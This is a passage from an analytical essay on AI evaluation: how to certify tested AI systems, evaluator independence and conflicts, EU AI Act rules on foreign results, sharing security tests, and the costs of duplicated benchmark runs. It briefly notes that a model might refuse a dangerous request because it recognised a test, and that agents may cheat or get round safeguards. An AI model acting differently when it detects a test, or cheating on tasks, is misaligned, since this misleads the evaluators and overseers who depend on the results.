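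The rest of the system can greatly affect a model's score, as it did for Claude Fable 5. Its filters refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. In some tests, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the refused prompts, and the two models together came first on the Artificial Analysis index. Fable 5's standing dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. A change to the filters could therefore alter the score even if the model stayed the same.

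Customers can also change the system, since many services let them choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. On the current version of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs about ten times as much. A company that buys the model because of the 58 and then runs it at low effort is relying on a score that doesn't apply to the setting it uses. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* at least names both the effort level and the fallback setting in its page title.

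A certificate for an AI system would have to identify:

- the exact model version and the service that runs it
- the hidden instructions, tools, filters, fallback model and effort level
- the benchmark version and set of questions, along with the test settings that a common specification covers
- the dates of the test
- the use and languages for which the result is meant to hold.

The developer of a hosted system may not want to reveal the system's instructions or filters. It could instead give each configuration a version number and promise to issue a new one whenever any part changes. The buyer could then tell when the certificate no longer matched the service, without learning how the filters work.

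Not every change requires a complete new test:

| What changes | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces or compresses the model | Repeat the full test |
| The developer changes the instructions, filters or fallback model | Repeat the safety tests and a sample of the others |
| The customer gives an agent new tools or permissions | Test what the agent can now do, including harmful actions |
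| The customer adds a new language or use | Test that language or use |
| Someone finds an error or leak in the benchmark | Correct the score from stored answers if possible, and otherwise use new questions |
| Someone finds a better scaffold or a new way round the safeguards | Repeat any test in which the model had failed or resisted |

The last row applies even to an open-weight model that nobody has altered, because a better scaffold might let it do next month what it failed to do in the test. Certificates that a model can't do something dangerous should therefore expire sooner than certificates that it can do something useful.

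A small sample is often enough to detect a change. Suppose an evaluator reruns 200 of the original questions after an update. The system now fails 10 that it used to pass and passes 2 that it used to fail, so its score has dropped by 4 points. Using the paired comparison from the 2024 pilot, the standard error is

√(12 − 8² / 200) / 200 ≈ 1.7 points.

The drop is more than twice that, which is a good reason to run the full test. An agent whose results vary a lot from run to run would need several attempts at each question.

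All of this depends on someone noticing the change. A certificate could require the developer to report updates, and could expire on a fixed date in case the developer doesn't. A three-month limit would catch unreported changes sooner than a one-year limit, but it would require four tests a year instead of one, which would use up some of the savings from mutual recognition.

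## Who counts as a trusted tester, and what governments accept

A certificate can be worthless if its issuer is incompetent or biased, even if it names the right model version. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 would reduce much of that concern, but no laboratory seems to hold it for tests of the most capable language models. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that many people question both the state of the science and the independence of the field.

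Outsiders can partly check an evaluator's competence. A buyer could ask the evaluator to repeat a simple test with a known result, such as DeepSeek V4's on GPQA-Diamond. Independence is harder to check, because a developer's influence on an evaluator may not show in the scores. A government that wants to use a foreign result must also check whether its own law allows it.

### The conditions in AEF-1

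Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues (2025) wrote *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The standard is meant to let readers check whether an evaluation is independent. One contributor was METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, according to its progress report (METR, 2025). The standard applies to one evaluation at a time, so an organisation could meet it in one project and not in the next. Adan and colleagues summarise its conditions as access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency.

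Access means that evaluators can at least ask the system their own open-ended questions and, ideally, examine the model's internal workings. CAISI didn't need permission to do this with V4, because anyone can download the model. The developer of a hosted model decides who gets access and how much. An evaluator who can only send questions may not be able to tell whether a model refused a dangerous request because it recognised a test.

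Resources include time and enough computing power to try something, look at the result and try again. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time, information or access. Breaking a model's safeguards shows that they can fail even if the test lasted only two days, so a shortage of time matters most when an evaluator finds nothing and might have succeeded with another week.

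Analytic autonomy means that the evaluator decides what to test, how to test it and how to present the results. A separate clause rules out organisational or financial control by the developer. If a developer lets an evaluator test a model for help with cyberattacks only in English, the score may be accurate, but the evaluator lacks analytic autonomy because the developer has restricted what it can test.

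For transparency, evaluators must explain their methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The standard includes a checklist that covers, for example, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

An evaluator could meet all four conditions and still run a bad test. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the τ-bench airline tasks, and access, resources and autonomy would not have prevented this. Transparency would have helped only if an outsider had read the tasks and noticed the flaw.

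### Conflicts that the checklist misses

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are much weaker than those of medical journals. Its employment question covers only people who currently work for both sides. Someone who left a developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 included an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, and the checklist answer was still "No". The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about the 48 months before submission.

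AEF-1 also bars a developer from controlling its assessor, but it doesn't bar a competitor from doing so. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over the company. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

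The Forum could close both gaps by rewriting a few questions. The job talks are less damaging to METR than they first appear, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as the source. A reader who knows about the talks can discount the findings or look for a second opinion.

Evaluators' need for future access is a harder problem. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody on its staff has ever worked for the developer. A disclosure form can't do much about this, because nearly every evaluator a developer chooses has the same incentive. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators so that they depend less on developers for money. They would still need the developer's permission to test a hosted model before its release.

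The Federation overstates the problem when it complains that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. CAISI chose to test V4 and GLM-5.2, and neither developer could have stopped it. The complaint is more accurate for hosted models.

### When access produces evidence

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedding outside evaluators in their companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for this. Evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its public release, but some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't assess by testing the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this,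 as it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a letter on the terms for embedding evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. They should also have full editorial control, funding that continues after an unflattering report, and pay that does not depend on what they find. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy. They would also have to embed several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which is especially useful to outsiders, who could then see how much a conclusion depends on who reached it. Several signatories run organisations that could win this work, so there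 is reason to read the demands for access and funding with some care.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), also from September, considers how to make evaluation results useful now that companies have promised access. The distinction between access and evidence matters a great deal for mutual recognition, because an evaluator who reads a company's internal records may be convinced, but a foreign ministry sees only the published report. The ministry needs a claim specific enough to be proved wrong and enough of the data to check it.

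METR had unusually deep access when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

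The table is good practice because readers at least know what is missing. But another institute can't check the conclusions against evidence it can't see, so it has to decide whether to trust METR. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have read it differently. Deeper access can make a result more informative but harder for other institutes to accept. CAISI learned much less about DeepSeek's internal practices than METR learned about Anthropic's, but anyone can download V4 and run the GPQA-Diamond questions again.

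Companies have also interpreted their promises in different ways. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. The word "embedded" therefore doesn't reliably show what an evaluator saw, and a reader has to check the contract terms.

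*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that such contracts give evaluators the same access as the senior staff who do similar risk assessments. It also suggests rotating evaluators, since people who return to the same company may become too close to its staff. If a new evaluator reached the same conclusion, other institutions would also have some evidence that it didn't depend on one team.

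### Scoring evaluators or certifying people

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models in the EU, is developing a system to score evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published its response in October. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the skills to run evaluations, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts were broadly positive but suggested changes to how the AI Office would score financial and management independence. The AI Office says the result is its current view and may change.

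When scores are added together, high expertise can make up for low independence. If one evaluator gets 9 out of 10 for expertise and 3 for independence, while another gets 6 for each, both total 12, but the developer may have considerable influence over the first. A minimum score for independence would prevent that trade-off. AEF-1 avoids it by setting a separate minimum for each condition, but it doesn't show which of two qualifying evaluators knows more about biology.

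The right qualifications also depend on why a developer hired the evaluator. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming a claim, adding an independent method, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. An expert on viruses may be very well qualified to design new biology questions but poorly qualified to check a coding agent's score. A single overall grade would hide this difference, as a laboratory's certificate does when the reader doesn't see its scope.

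In September 2025, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted more than 524 companies in AI assurance, which involves checking AI systems and reporting whether customers can trust them. These companies added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and the department thought their contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell. Independent firms made up a fairly small part of the market.

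The best reason to accredit assurance firms soon is that a buyer can't investigate hundreds of them. Accreditation could also help a competent newcomer compete with a famous consultancy. But AI assurance, like AI testing, has few settled standards. The roadmap began with individual practitioners, with plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework that could lead to professional certification. Certifying people is easier to start than accrediting firms, but a certified expert can still work for a firm that depends on the developer for most of its income.

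| | AEF-1 | The Commission's proposal | The UK roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it assesses | One evaluation | The evaluator | Individual professionals, to begin with |
| Form | Minimum conditions and a checklist | A score | A code of ethics and a skills framework |
| Competence | Mostly left to the reader | Knowledge of the field and evaluation skills | Professional skills |
| Independence | No control by the developer, and disclosure of conflicts | Freedom from the developer's influence | Professional ethics |
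| Does it make a result valid abroad? | No | No, though it may affect what the AI Office accepts | No |

### What EU law does with a foreign result

The EU's AI Act allows for recognising results from competent foreign testing bodies, but only if they meet the Act's requirements and the EU has "concluded an agreement to that extent" with their country. *Recital 127*, which sets out these conditions, also says the European Commission should actively pursue such agreements.

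Under the EU AI Act, a notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to check whether products meet the law. Article 39 allows the EU to authorise a foreign body to do this work if the EU has an agreement with the body's country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent level of compliance. The article has applied since August 2025, but no agreement covering the Act seems to be in force. A Korean laboratory with excellent staff and internationally respected accreditation could therefore still be unable to issue a certificate under the Act.

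The Act is stricter than AEF-1 about competitors. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the system's developer, anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and the developer's competitors. It also can't offer consultancy that would compromise its judgement. Its certificates last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system, but a substantial change requires a new assessment.

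Article 39 matters for fewer systems than its wording suggests. The Act's high-risk category includes software used to choose job applicants or judge credit. For these systems, the developer normally checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. The developer can use tests from a laboratory in Seoul without a recognition agreement, because it takes legal responsibility for the conclusion.

Notified bodies have a bigger role in some biometric systems and in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. A developer can still put a foreign test report in its file, and the report may persuade the notified body, but the notified body doesn't have to accept it. If the notified body isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it has to run adequate ones itself.

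The EU has some time to negotiate before most developers need this route. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### The separate rules for general-purpose models

Models such as GPT-5 and Claude come under a different part of the Act, which has no notified bodies or certificates. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained enforcement powers a year later. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, have to evaluate them and reduce the risks. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

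Developers who sign the Code agree to test their own models and to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They can skip the independent evaluation if they look for a qualified evaluator in good time and can't find one, or if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. To use the second exception, a developer compares the two models on lighter benchmarks and checks for differences that could add to the risk.

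This second exception allows developers to reuse earlier work across a series of similar models. A developer might avoid a full new evaluation for a slightly smaller version of last month's model. The exception doesn't cover results from other institutions, so it doesn't oblige the Commission to accept CAISI's assessment of a different model.

Still, the Code doesn't appear to require outside evaluators to be European. METR could evaluate a model in California, and the AI Office could count the work if it judged METR qualified and independent. For the most advanced models, the proposed scoring system may therefore do more for cross-border acceptance than Article 39. The AI Office can change a scoring system much faster than the EU can negotiate a treaty, but developers also have less assurance that work accepted this year would be accepted next year.

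The Code also doesn't define the "appropriate" access it calls for, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They propose a common set of access levels. An American evaluator and a French one could then each state which level they had, which would help the AI Office compare their reports.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself. Under the Act, it can get access through a developer's online interface and further means such as source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft rules that would also cover the model's trained parameters, the computers that run it, and any access that the developer's own employees have. With this much access, the Commission would need other people's results less, but it would still have to find the staff and computing power to run its own evaluations.

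### What other governments have agreed

Li (2026), in *China standardizes AI testing to push industry from scale to quality*, reports that China is writing national standards for measuring AI performance and setting up dedicated measurement centres. The plans cover 14 sectors, including healthcare, manufacturing and transport. Common standards and centres could help Chinese laboratories get the same score for the same system. But they don't oblige China to accept a foreign laboratory's score, and a foreign exporter could face an extra test if Chinese methods differ from those used elsewhere.

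Singapore's government developed AI Verify, a voluntary framework and set of software tools for testing AI systems, and has tried to connect it to foreign frameworks. In 2023 Singapore and the American institute NIST published a mapping that lists which parts of AI Verify correspond to parts of NIST's framework for managing AI risks. Singapore later produced a similar mapping for ISO/IEC 42001. If a bank has already documented for AI Verify how staff can override its credit model, it can find the matching item in NIST's framework and reuse the document.

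The bank saves some paperwork, but nobody in the United States has agreed to accept its test results. Both foreign frameworks also deal mainly with how an organisation manages AI, so two companies could match every item on the mapping and still use different prompts and scoring code.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works more directly on methods. UK AISI expects the Network's agreed best practices to make evaluations more comparable. Members can still reject one another's results, even when the other institute followed those practices carefully.

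| Measure | Does it recognise foreign results? | What it does now |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Only under an agreement, and none seems to cover AI | Provides a legal route that nobody can use yet |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Not automatically, but the AI Office may consider a foreign evaluator's work | Sets duties for developers and conditions for evaluators |
| China's standards and measurement centres | No | Aligns methods within China |
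| Singapore's mappings | No | Aligns frameworks and saves some paperwork |
| The International Network's guidance | No | Aligns methods among ten members |

### Whether to accept foreign security tests

Governments have the most reason to share tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, but these are also the tests where they have the most reason to distrust each other's results. Marta Granados Hernández, in a 2026 opinion piece for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, reports that Britain's institute was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos before release. Within a week, the institute published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. A country that refused to rely on foreign results would have had only Anthropic's own account.

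National institutes can also draw on secret threat information that developers don't have. If ten governments each built their own test of whether a model could help make a biological weapon, ten sets of staff would handle dangerous questions and answers. Relying on one or two institutes would reduce the chance of a leak, and few countries have enough specialists for such work.

However, a government that accepts a secret test can't check the tasks or the marking. The Network's members have not settled this, and UK AISI lists what to share about concerning capabilities as an open question. According to Granados Hernández, governments don't want to depend on classified American assessments any more than on companies' claims. A country with a leading developer also has a commercial interest in good results for that developer's models. The country's intelligence services might prefer not to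 disclose a weakness they could exploit.

Even an institute whose motives nobody doubts has limited influence. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told Granados Hernández that no single outside evaluator was likely to set global standards. The institute also can't force a company or government to act on its findings.

Governments could reasonably treat warnings and reassurances differently. If a foreign institute reports that a model can break into a power grid's computers, another government can delay using the model while it investigates, and a false alarm will usually cause only that delay. Bradley can imagine sharing warnings about catastrophic risks even with China. A finding that a model is safe needs more support, because a government that accepts a mistaken one may take no precautions.

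A rough calculation shows when a second test is worth paying for. Let *p* be the chance that the foreign institute has missed a serious danger, *d* the chance that a second test would find it, *L* the loss that finding it would prevent, and *C* the cost of the test. The second test is worthwhile if

p × d × L > C.

Suppose *p* is 5%, *d* is 60% and *L* is £100 million. The government should be willing to pay up to £3 million for its own test. If it copies the first institute's tasks and scaffold, it will probably miss the same things, and if that lowers *d* to 10%, the test is worth only £500,000.

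A government therefore needs to know how the foreign institute tested the model, both to estimate *p* and to design a test without the same weaknesses. Canada's institute has suggested giving trusted governments more detail than the public, which would help. But trust often follows older alliances. Bradley attributes the strength of the American and British partnership to Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement among five English-speaking countries. Kenya and Singapore belong to the International Network but not to Five Eyes, so they may receive a verdict on a dangerous model without the methods behind it.

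## How much testing is duplicated, and what sharing would save

A government that receives a verdict on a dangerous model without the methods behind it will probably want to run its own test. How much money that wastes depends on the test. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs less than $2 on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and about $595 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An institution that accepts somebody else's GPQA-Diamond score therefore saves hardly anything except staff time.

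### What one evaluation costs

Agent tests are expensive because a single task can take dozens of steps, and the agent calls the model at least once for each step. The best-known public accounts come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on several benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, with nine models and nine benchmarks. That is less than $2 per attempt, but the cost varies enormously between agents. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, lists what HAL's complete runs cost, where a complete run means that one agent attempts every task in a benchmark:

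| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SciCode | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| USACO | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | 50 | $22 | $180 |

The median costs for all seven benchmarks add up to $790. The often-quoted $2,829 GAIA run cost 20 times the median for that benchmark.

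The $2,829 figure may also be out of date. The run seems to have used OpenAI's o3, since Hugging Face mentions an o3 run on GAIA at almost the same price. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated HAL's costs from its records of token use and found 16 o3 runs priced at five times OpenAI's later rates. If the GAIA run is one of them, it would cost about $570 at the later rates. For two runs of Anthropic models, HAL's records had apparently counted stored text twice, and correcting this reduced one listed cost from $1,790 to $180. Most of the listed costs are sound, with a median ratio of listed to recalculated cost of 1.00 across 333 runs. But the largest errors made runs look too expensive, so the highest listed costs are the most doubtful.

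Newer models haven't made these tests cheap. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected prices in June 2026 for one run of each of five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Claude 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | $715 | $760 | $935 |
| SWT-bench | $735 | $460 | $810 |
| Commit0 | $674 | $300 | $64 |
| GAIA | $1,305 | $122 | $297 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $2,270 | $1,453 | $641 |
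| All five | $5,699 | $3,095 | $2,747 |

Running GAIA on the Claude model cost more than ten times as much as running it on GPT-5.5, so the saving from accepting a result depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, costs even more. Hugging Face puts one evaluation at about $9,500, including $8,000 for the agent's use of OpenAI's o1 and $1,320 for an LLM judge. A version from OpenAI that doesn't run the agent's code costs about $4,200.

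All these prices are for a single run, and agents' results can vary a lot between runs. Running all of HAL's tests eight times would cost about $320,000, and eight PaperBench evaluations would cost more than $75,000.

Most published results were much cheaper to produce. Batzner and colleagues estimate the cost of reproducing the roughly 230,000 results in the Every Eval Ever database. They assume that each result took 1,000 questions, with 100 tokens of input and 20 of output per question, and that an LLM judge added 60% to both. With a model that charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, one result costs

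0.16 × $3 + 0.032 × $15 = $0.96,

and the whole database costs about $221,000. Using a very cheap model with no judge would reduce this to about $4,000, while a more expensive model with a judge would raise it to about $370,000.

The estimate leaves out agents, repeated runs and models that reason at length before answering. If reasoning made each answer 2,000 tokens long instead of 20, one result would cost about $30 even without a judge, and redoing the whole database would cost about $7 million. The estimate is the cost of redoing all the work, and doesn't measure how much of it anyone has already done twice.

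### Staff time and short deadlines

Staff time can cost more than running the model. Before HAL's team built its shared software, setting up a single agent benchmark could take one person a week. If that week costs an employer $5,000, the same money would cover about 30 median runs of the short version of SWE-bench Verified. HAL's software cut the setup to hours, and it runs tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, so an evaluation that might have taken weeks also finishes in hours.

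Testers of unreleased models also have less time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model, with a usage limit.

Under those conditions, duplicated runs use up access that testers can't buy more of. Suppose the limit allows 4,000 attempts before release, and four testers each use 500 of them on the same benchmark. If three of them accepted the fourth's result, they would free 1,500 attempts for tests that nobody has run. But a mistake by the fourth tester might then go unnoticed until after the release.

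Some tests also need expensive materials. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models, has been asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At that price, information about ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, not including the cost of running the tests. Few institutions could afford to build their own version, so it makes sense to share one, but a leak becomes more likely with every additional institution that has the information.

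### How often institutions repeat the same test

A Hugging Face article by members of the EvalEval Coalition, the group behind Every Eval Ever, claims that the field keeps paying for the same evaluations. It describes an AI company, a university group, an audit organisation and a journalist who each pay to run overlapping tests on overlapping models. Almost none of them publish the individual answers in a form that the next tester could use. The article doesn't count such cases, and its authors have an interest in the claim because they run a database for sharing results.

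The public record seems to contradict them. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs that Reuel and colleagues examined, 98.2% had scores from only one party.

Both findings could be true, because many repeat runs never become public. A company choosing a coding agent may test five of them and publish nothing. Developers also test while they build a product, and Shi and colleagues describe development cycles with dozens of benchmark runs. Most of those runs aren't duplicates, because the developer has changed the agent and needs a new score. But a team may also rerun rival agents for comparison, and it could in principle use somebody else's scores for those.

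The 98.2% figure also gives cheap and expensive tests equal weight. Suppose testers covered 1,000 combinations. For 982 of them, one party ran a $10 test once. For the other 18, five parties each ran a $1,000 agent test. The testers spent $99,820 in total, and about 72% of that ($72,000) paid for second and later runs, although 98.2% of the combinations have only one reporting party.

Nobody knows the real share, but HAL's search for earlier results suggests that it may be much lower for agents. The team found none for any of its models on AssistantBench, a set of web tasks. Only two of HAL's nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models with the same scaffold. Two teams that had tested the same model on the same agent benchmark may therefore have run tests too different for one result to replace the other.

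Reuel and colleagues' count could also miss some public duplication. Their results came from 30 organisations, and some organisations that publish scores collect them from other testers. If the records list the collector as the reporting party, runs by two teams could look like the work of one.

Developers may repeat one another's tests when they compare a new model with its rivals. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, drawn at random from 64. In 22 of them, the developers copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. They reran the models they compared against under one set-up in only 8. Two language models coded the reports and no human has checked their work yet, so the numbers could change, but copying seems to be much more common than rerunning.

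Copying a score is an informal kind of mutual recognition. It saves the developer money, but the copied scores may not be comparable with the developer's own. Türkoğlu therefore recommends that developers retest rival models under one set-up and label any scores they copied. This would make the comparisons more reliable but also increase duplicated testing. Developers would have less reason to retest a rival model if its published score came with the full settings and individual answers.

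### A simple model of the savings

Suppose *N* institutions want results from the same set of benchmarks. Building the benchmarks and the software to run them costs *B*, and keeping a shared version working costs *S*. Running the tests on the models they care about costs *R*. If the institutions work separately, they pay

N(B + R).

If they share the benchmarks but each institution runs its own tests, they pay

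B + S + NR.

They could also let one institution run the tests and accept its results. If each of the others repeats a share *v* of the runs as a check, they pay

B + S + R + (N − 1)vR + A,

where *A* is the cost of accrediting the tester.

HAL's $40,000 is a reasonable figure for *R*. We assume that there are four institutions, that each of the others repeats 10% of the runs, that building nine benchmarks takes nine weeks of staff time at $5,000 a week, and that upkeep costs $15,000. The last three figures are guesses.

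| Arrangement | Building and upkeep | Running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate work | $180,000 | $160,000 | $340,000 |
| Shared benchmarks | $60,000 | $160,000 | $220,000 |
| Accepted results | $60,000 | $52,000 | $112,000, plus accreditation |

Sharing benchmarks saves building costs but leaves running costs at $160,000. To reduce running costs, the institutions have to accept one another's results. (The model slightly favours separate work, because it ignores what each institution would spend on maintaining its own benchmarks.)

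The institutions build the benchmarks once but run them again whenever important new models come out. Testing each new batch of models costs $160,000 if all four institutions run the benchmarks, or $52,000 if three of them accept the fourth's results. After a few batches, most of the savings come from accepting results, unless the benchmarks saturate so quickly that the institutions have to keep building new ones.

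The model also shows how much accreditation can cost before it stops being worthwhile. Compared with sharing benchmarks alone, accepting results saves

(N − 1)(1 − v)R = 3 × 0.9 × $40,000 = $108,000

for each batch. Accreditation that costs less than this pays for itself the first time the institutions use it. For GPQA-Diamond, where a run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $1.80, the same formula gives a saving of about $5 per model. If accreditation cost $20,000, it would have to cover about 4,000 models before it paid for itself. This is awkward for supporters of accreditation, because simple tests with known answers are the easiest to accredit. For PaperBench, the saving would be about $26,000 per model.

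Adding more institutions increases the savings, but only up to a point, because each one still has to pay for its checks. Accepting results divides the total running cost by

N / (1 + (N − 1)v).

If one institution runs the full evaluation and each of the others spends 10% of that cost on checks, sharing cuts the total cost by a factor of 3.1 with four institutions and 9.2 with a hundred. The factor can never exceed 10, however many institutions take part.

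The institutions could save more by checking less, but 10% is already a weak check. HAL made an average of about 268 attempts for each combination of model and benchmark, so each institution would repeat about 27. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error on 27 attempts is about

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 27) ≈ 19 percentage points.

Comparing results on the same tasks with the first tester's records might reduce this margin, but the check would still find only large errors. For a similar price, the three institutions could each rerun a different one of the nine benchmarks in full. That would check three benchmarks much better but leave the other six unchecked.

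### When repeated runs are worth their price

The model counts every repeat beyond the 10% check as an avoidable cost. But repeats by different institutions also show how much the institutions disagree, which a single tester can't discover.

Suppose again that scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between runs and 3 points between institutions. If one institution runs HAL's tests eight times, it pays about $320,000, and the standard deviation of its average score is

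√(9 + 25/8) ≈ 3.5 points.

If four institutions each run the tests twice, they pay $80,000 each, which also makes $320,000 in total. The standard deviation of their combined average is

√(9/4 + 25/8) ≈ 2.3 points.

For the same money, the four institutions get a more accurate average and learn how much their results differ. To do this, they have to pool their records and try to measure the same thing, unlike the institutes that used different prompts for SQuAD2.0 in the 2024 pilot.

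Dividing the repeats this way suits agent tests, which need several runs anyway. Accepting a single run from one institution is much cheaper, but partly because it omits repeats that a careful tester would want.

Cheaper testing may also lead to more testing. If accepting results cuts running costs from $160,000 to $52,000 and the institutions respond by testing three times as many models, they would spend $156,000, almost as much as before. They would get far more information for their money, but a government that expected to cut its testing budget would save little.

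Reuel and colleagues' collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. These make about 3.7 million possible pairs, of which fewer than 50,000 have a published score. Most of the others are probably not worth testing, but a buyer or regulator would want some of them tested if the price were lower.

### Savings from smaller tests

Institutions can also save money by using fewer questions, without relying on one another's scores. This works very well for benchmarks made up of single questions. Hugging Face describes research that cut the computing needed for Stanford's HELM tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping almost the same ranking of models. Other researchers reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. Four institutions that accept one another's results can cut their costs by at most a factor of 4, so for these benchmarks a smaller test saves far more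 than mutual recognition.

Agent benchmarks are harder to shrink. Many have only a few dozen tasks, and each task still requires a long run. Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. The reasoning is that a task nearly everyone solves, or nearly everyone fails, reveals little about which agent is better. If a share *p* of agents solve a task, the information it provides is proportional to

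p(1 − p),

which is highest when *p* is 50%.

Ndzomga removed 44–70% of the tasks, which reduces their number by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3, although Hugging Face gives the factor as 2 to 3.5. The saving in money can be larger than the saving in tasks, because the tasks that agents fail are often the most expensive to run. In Srinivasan and Menzies' data for SWE-bench, 27 of 48 tasks (56%) were of medium difficulty, but they accounted for only about 44% of the cost. Running only those tasks would therefore cut the number of tasks by 44% and the cost by about 56%.

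The smaller set is good for ranking agents. Even in Ndzomga's hardest comparison, which used agents with unfamiliar scaffolds, the best method ranked about 90% of pairs correctly. It was much less reliable for predicting an agent's score on the full benchmark. A buyer choosing between two agents could use the smaller set, but one who requires a score of at least 70% should probably pay for the full benchmark. The smaller set is also a poor way to predict running costs. On SWE-bench, medium-difficulty tasks alone underestimated the cost of the full benchmark by about 20%.

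Using an expensive result twice halves the cost, and Ndzomga's filter saves about as much. This casts doubt on another of Hugging Face's claims, that using each expensive result twice would save more than all methods of shrinking tests combined. The claim is more plausible for benchmarks that require the tester to train a model, because no general method exists for shrinking those.

Song and colleagues predict a model's score on an agent benchmark without running the agent, using the model's answers to about 100 cheap questions on subjects such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. Across 14 models and four agent benchmarks, the average error was less than 4 percentage points, and the method picked the better of two models about 85% of the time. It cost less than 1% of a full evaluation, a much bigger saving than Ndzomga's. But 14 models are a small sample, and a developer could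 train a model on the cheap questions without making it a better agent. The method also produces no transcript of an agent at work, so evaluators can't use it to check whether the agent cheated or did something dangerous.

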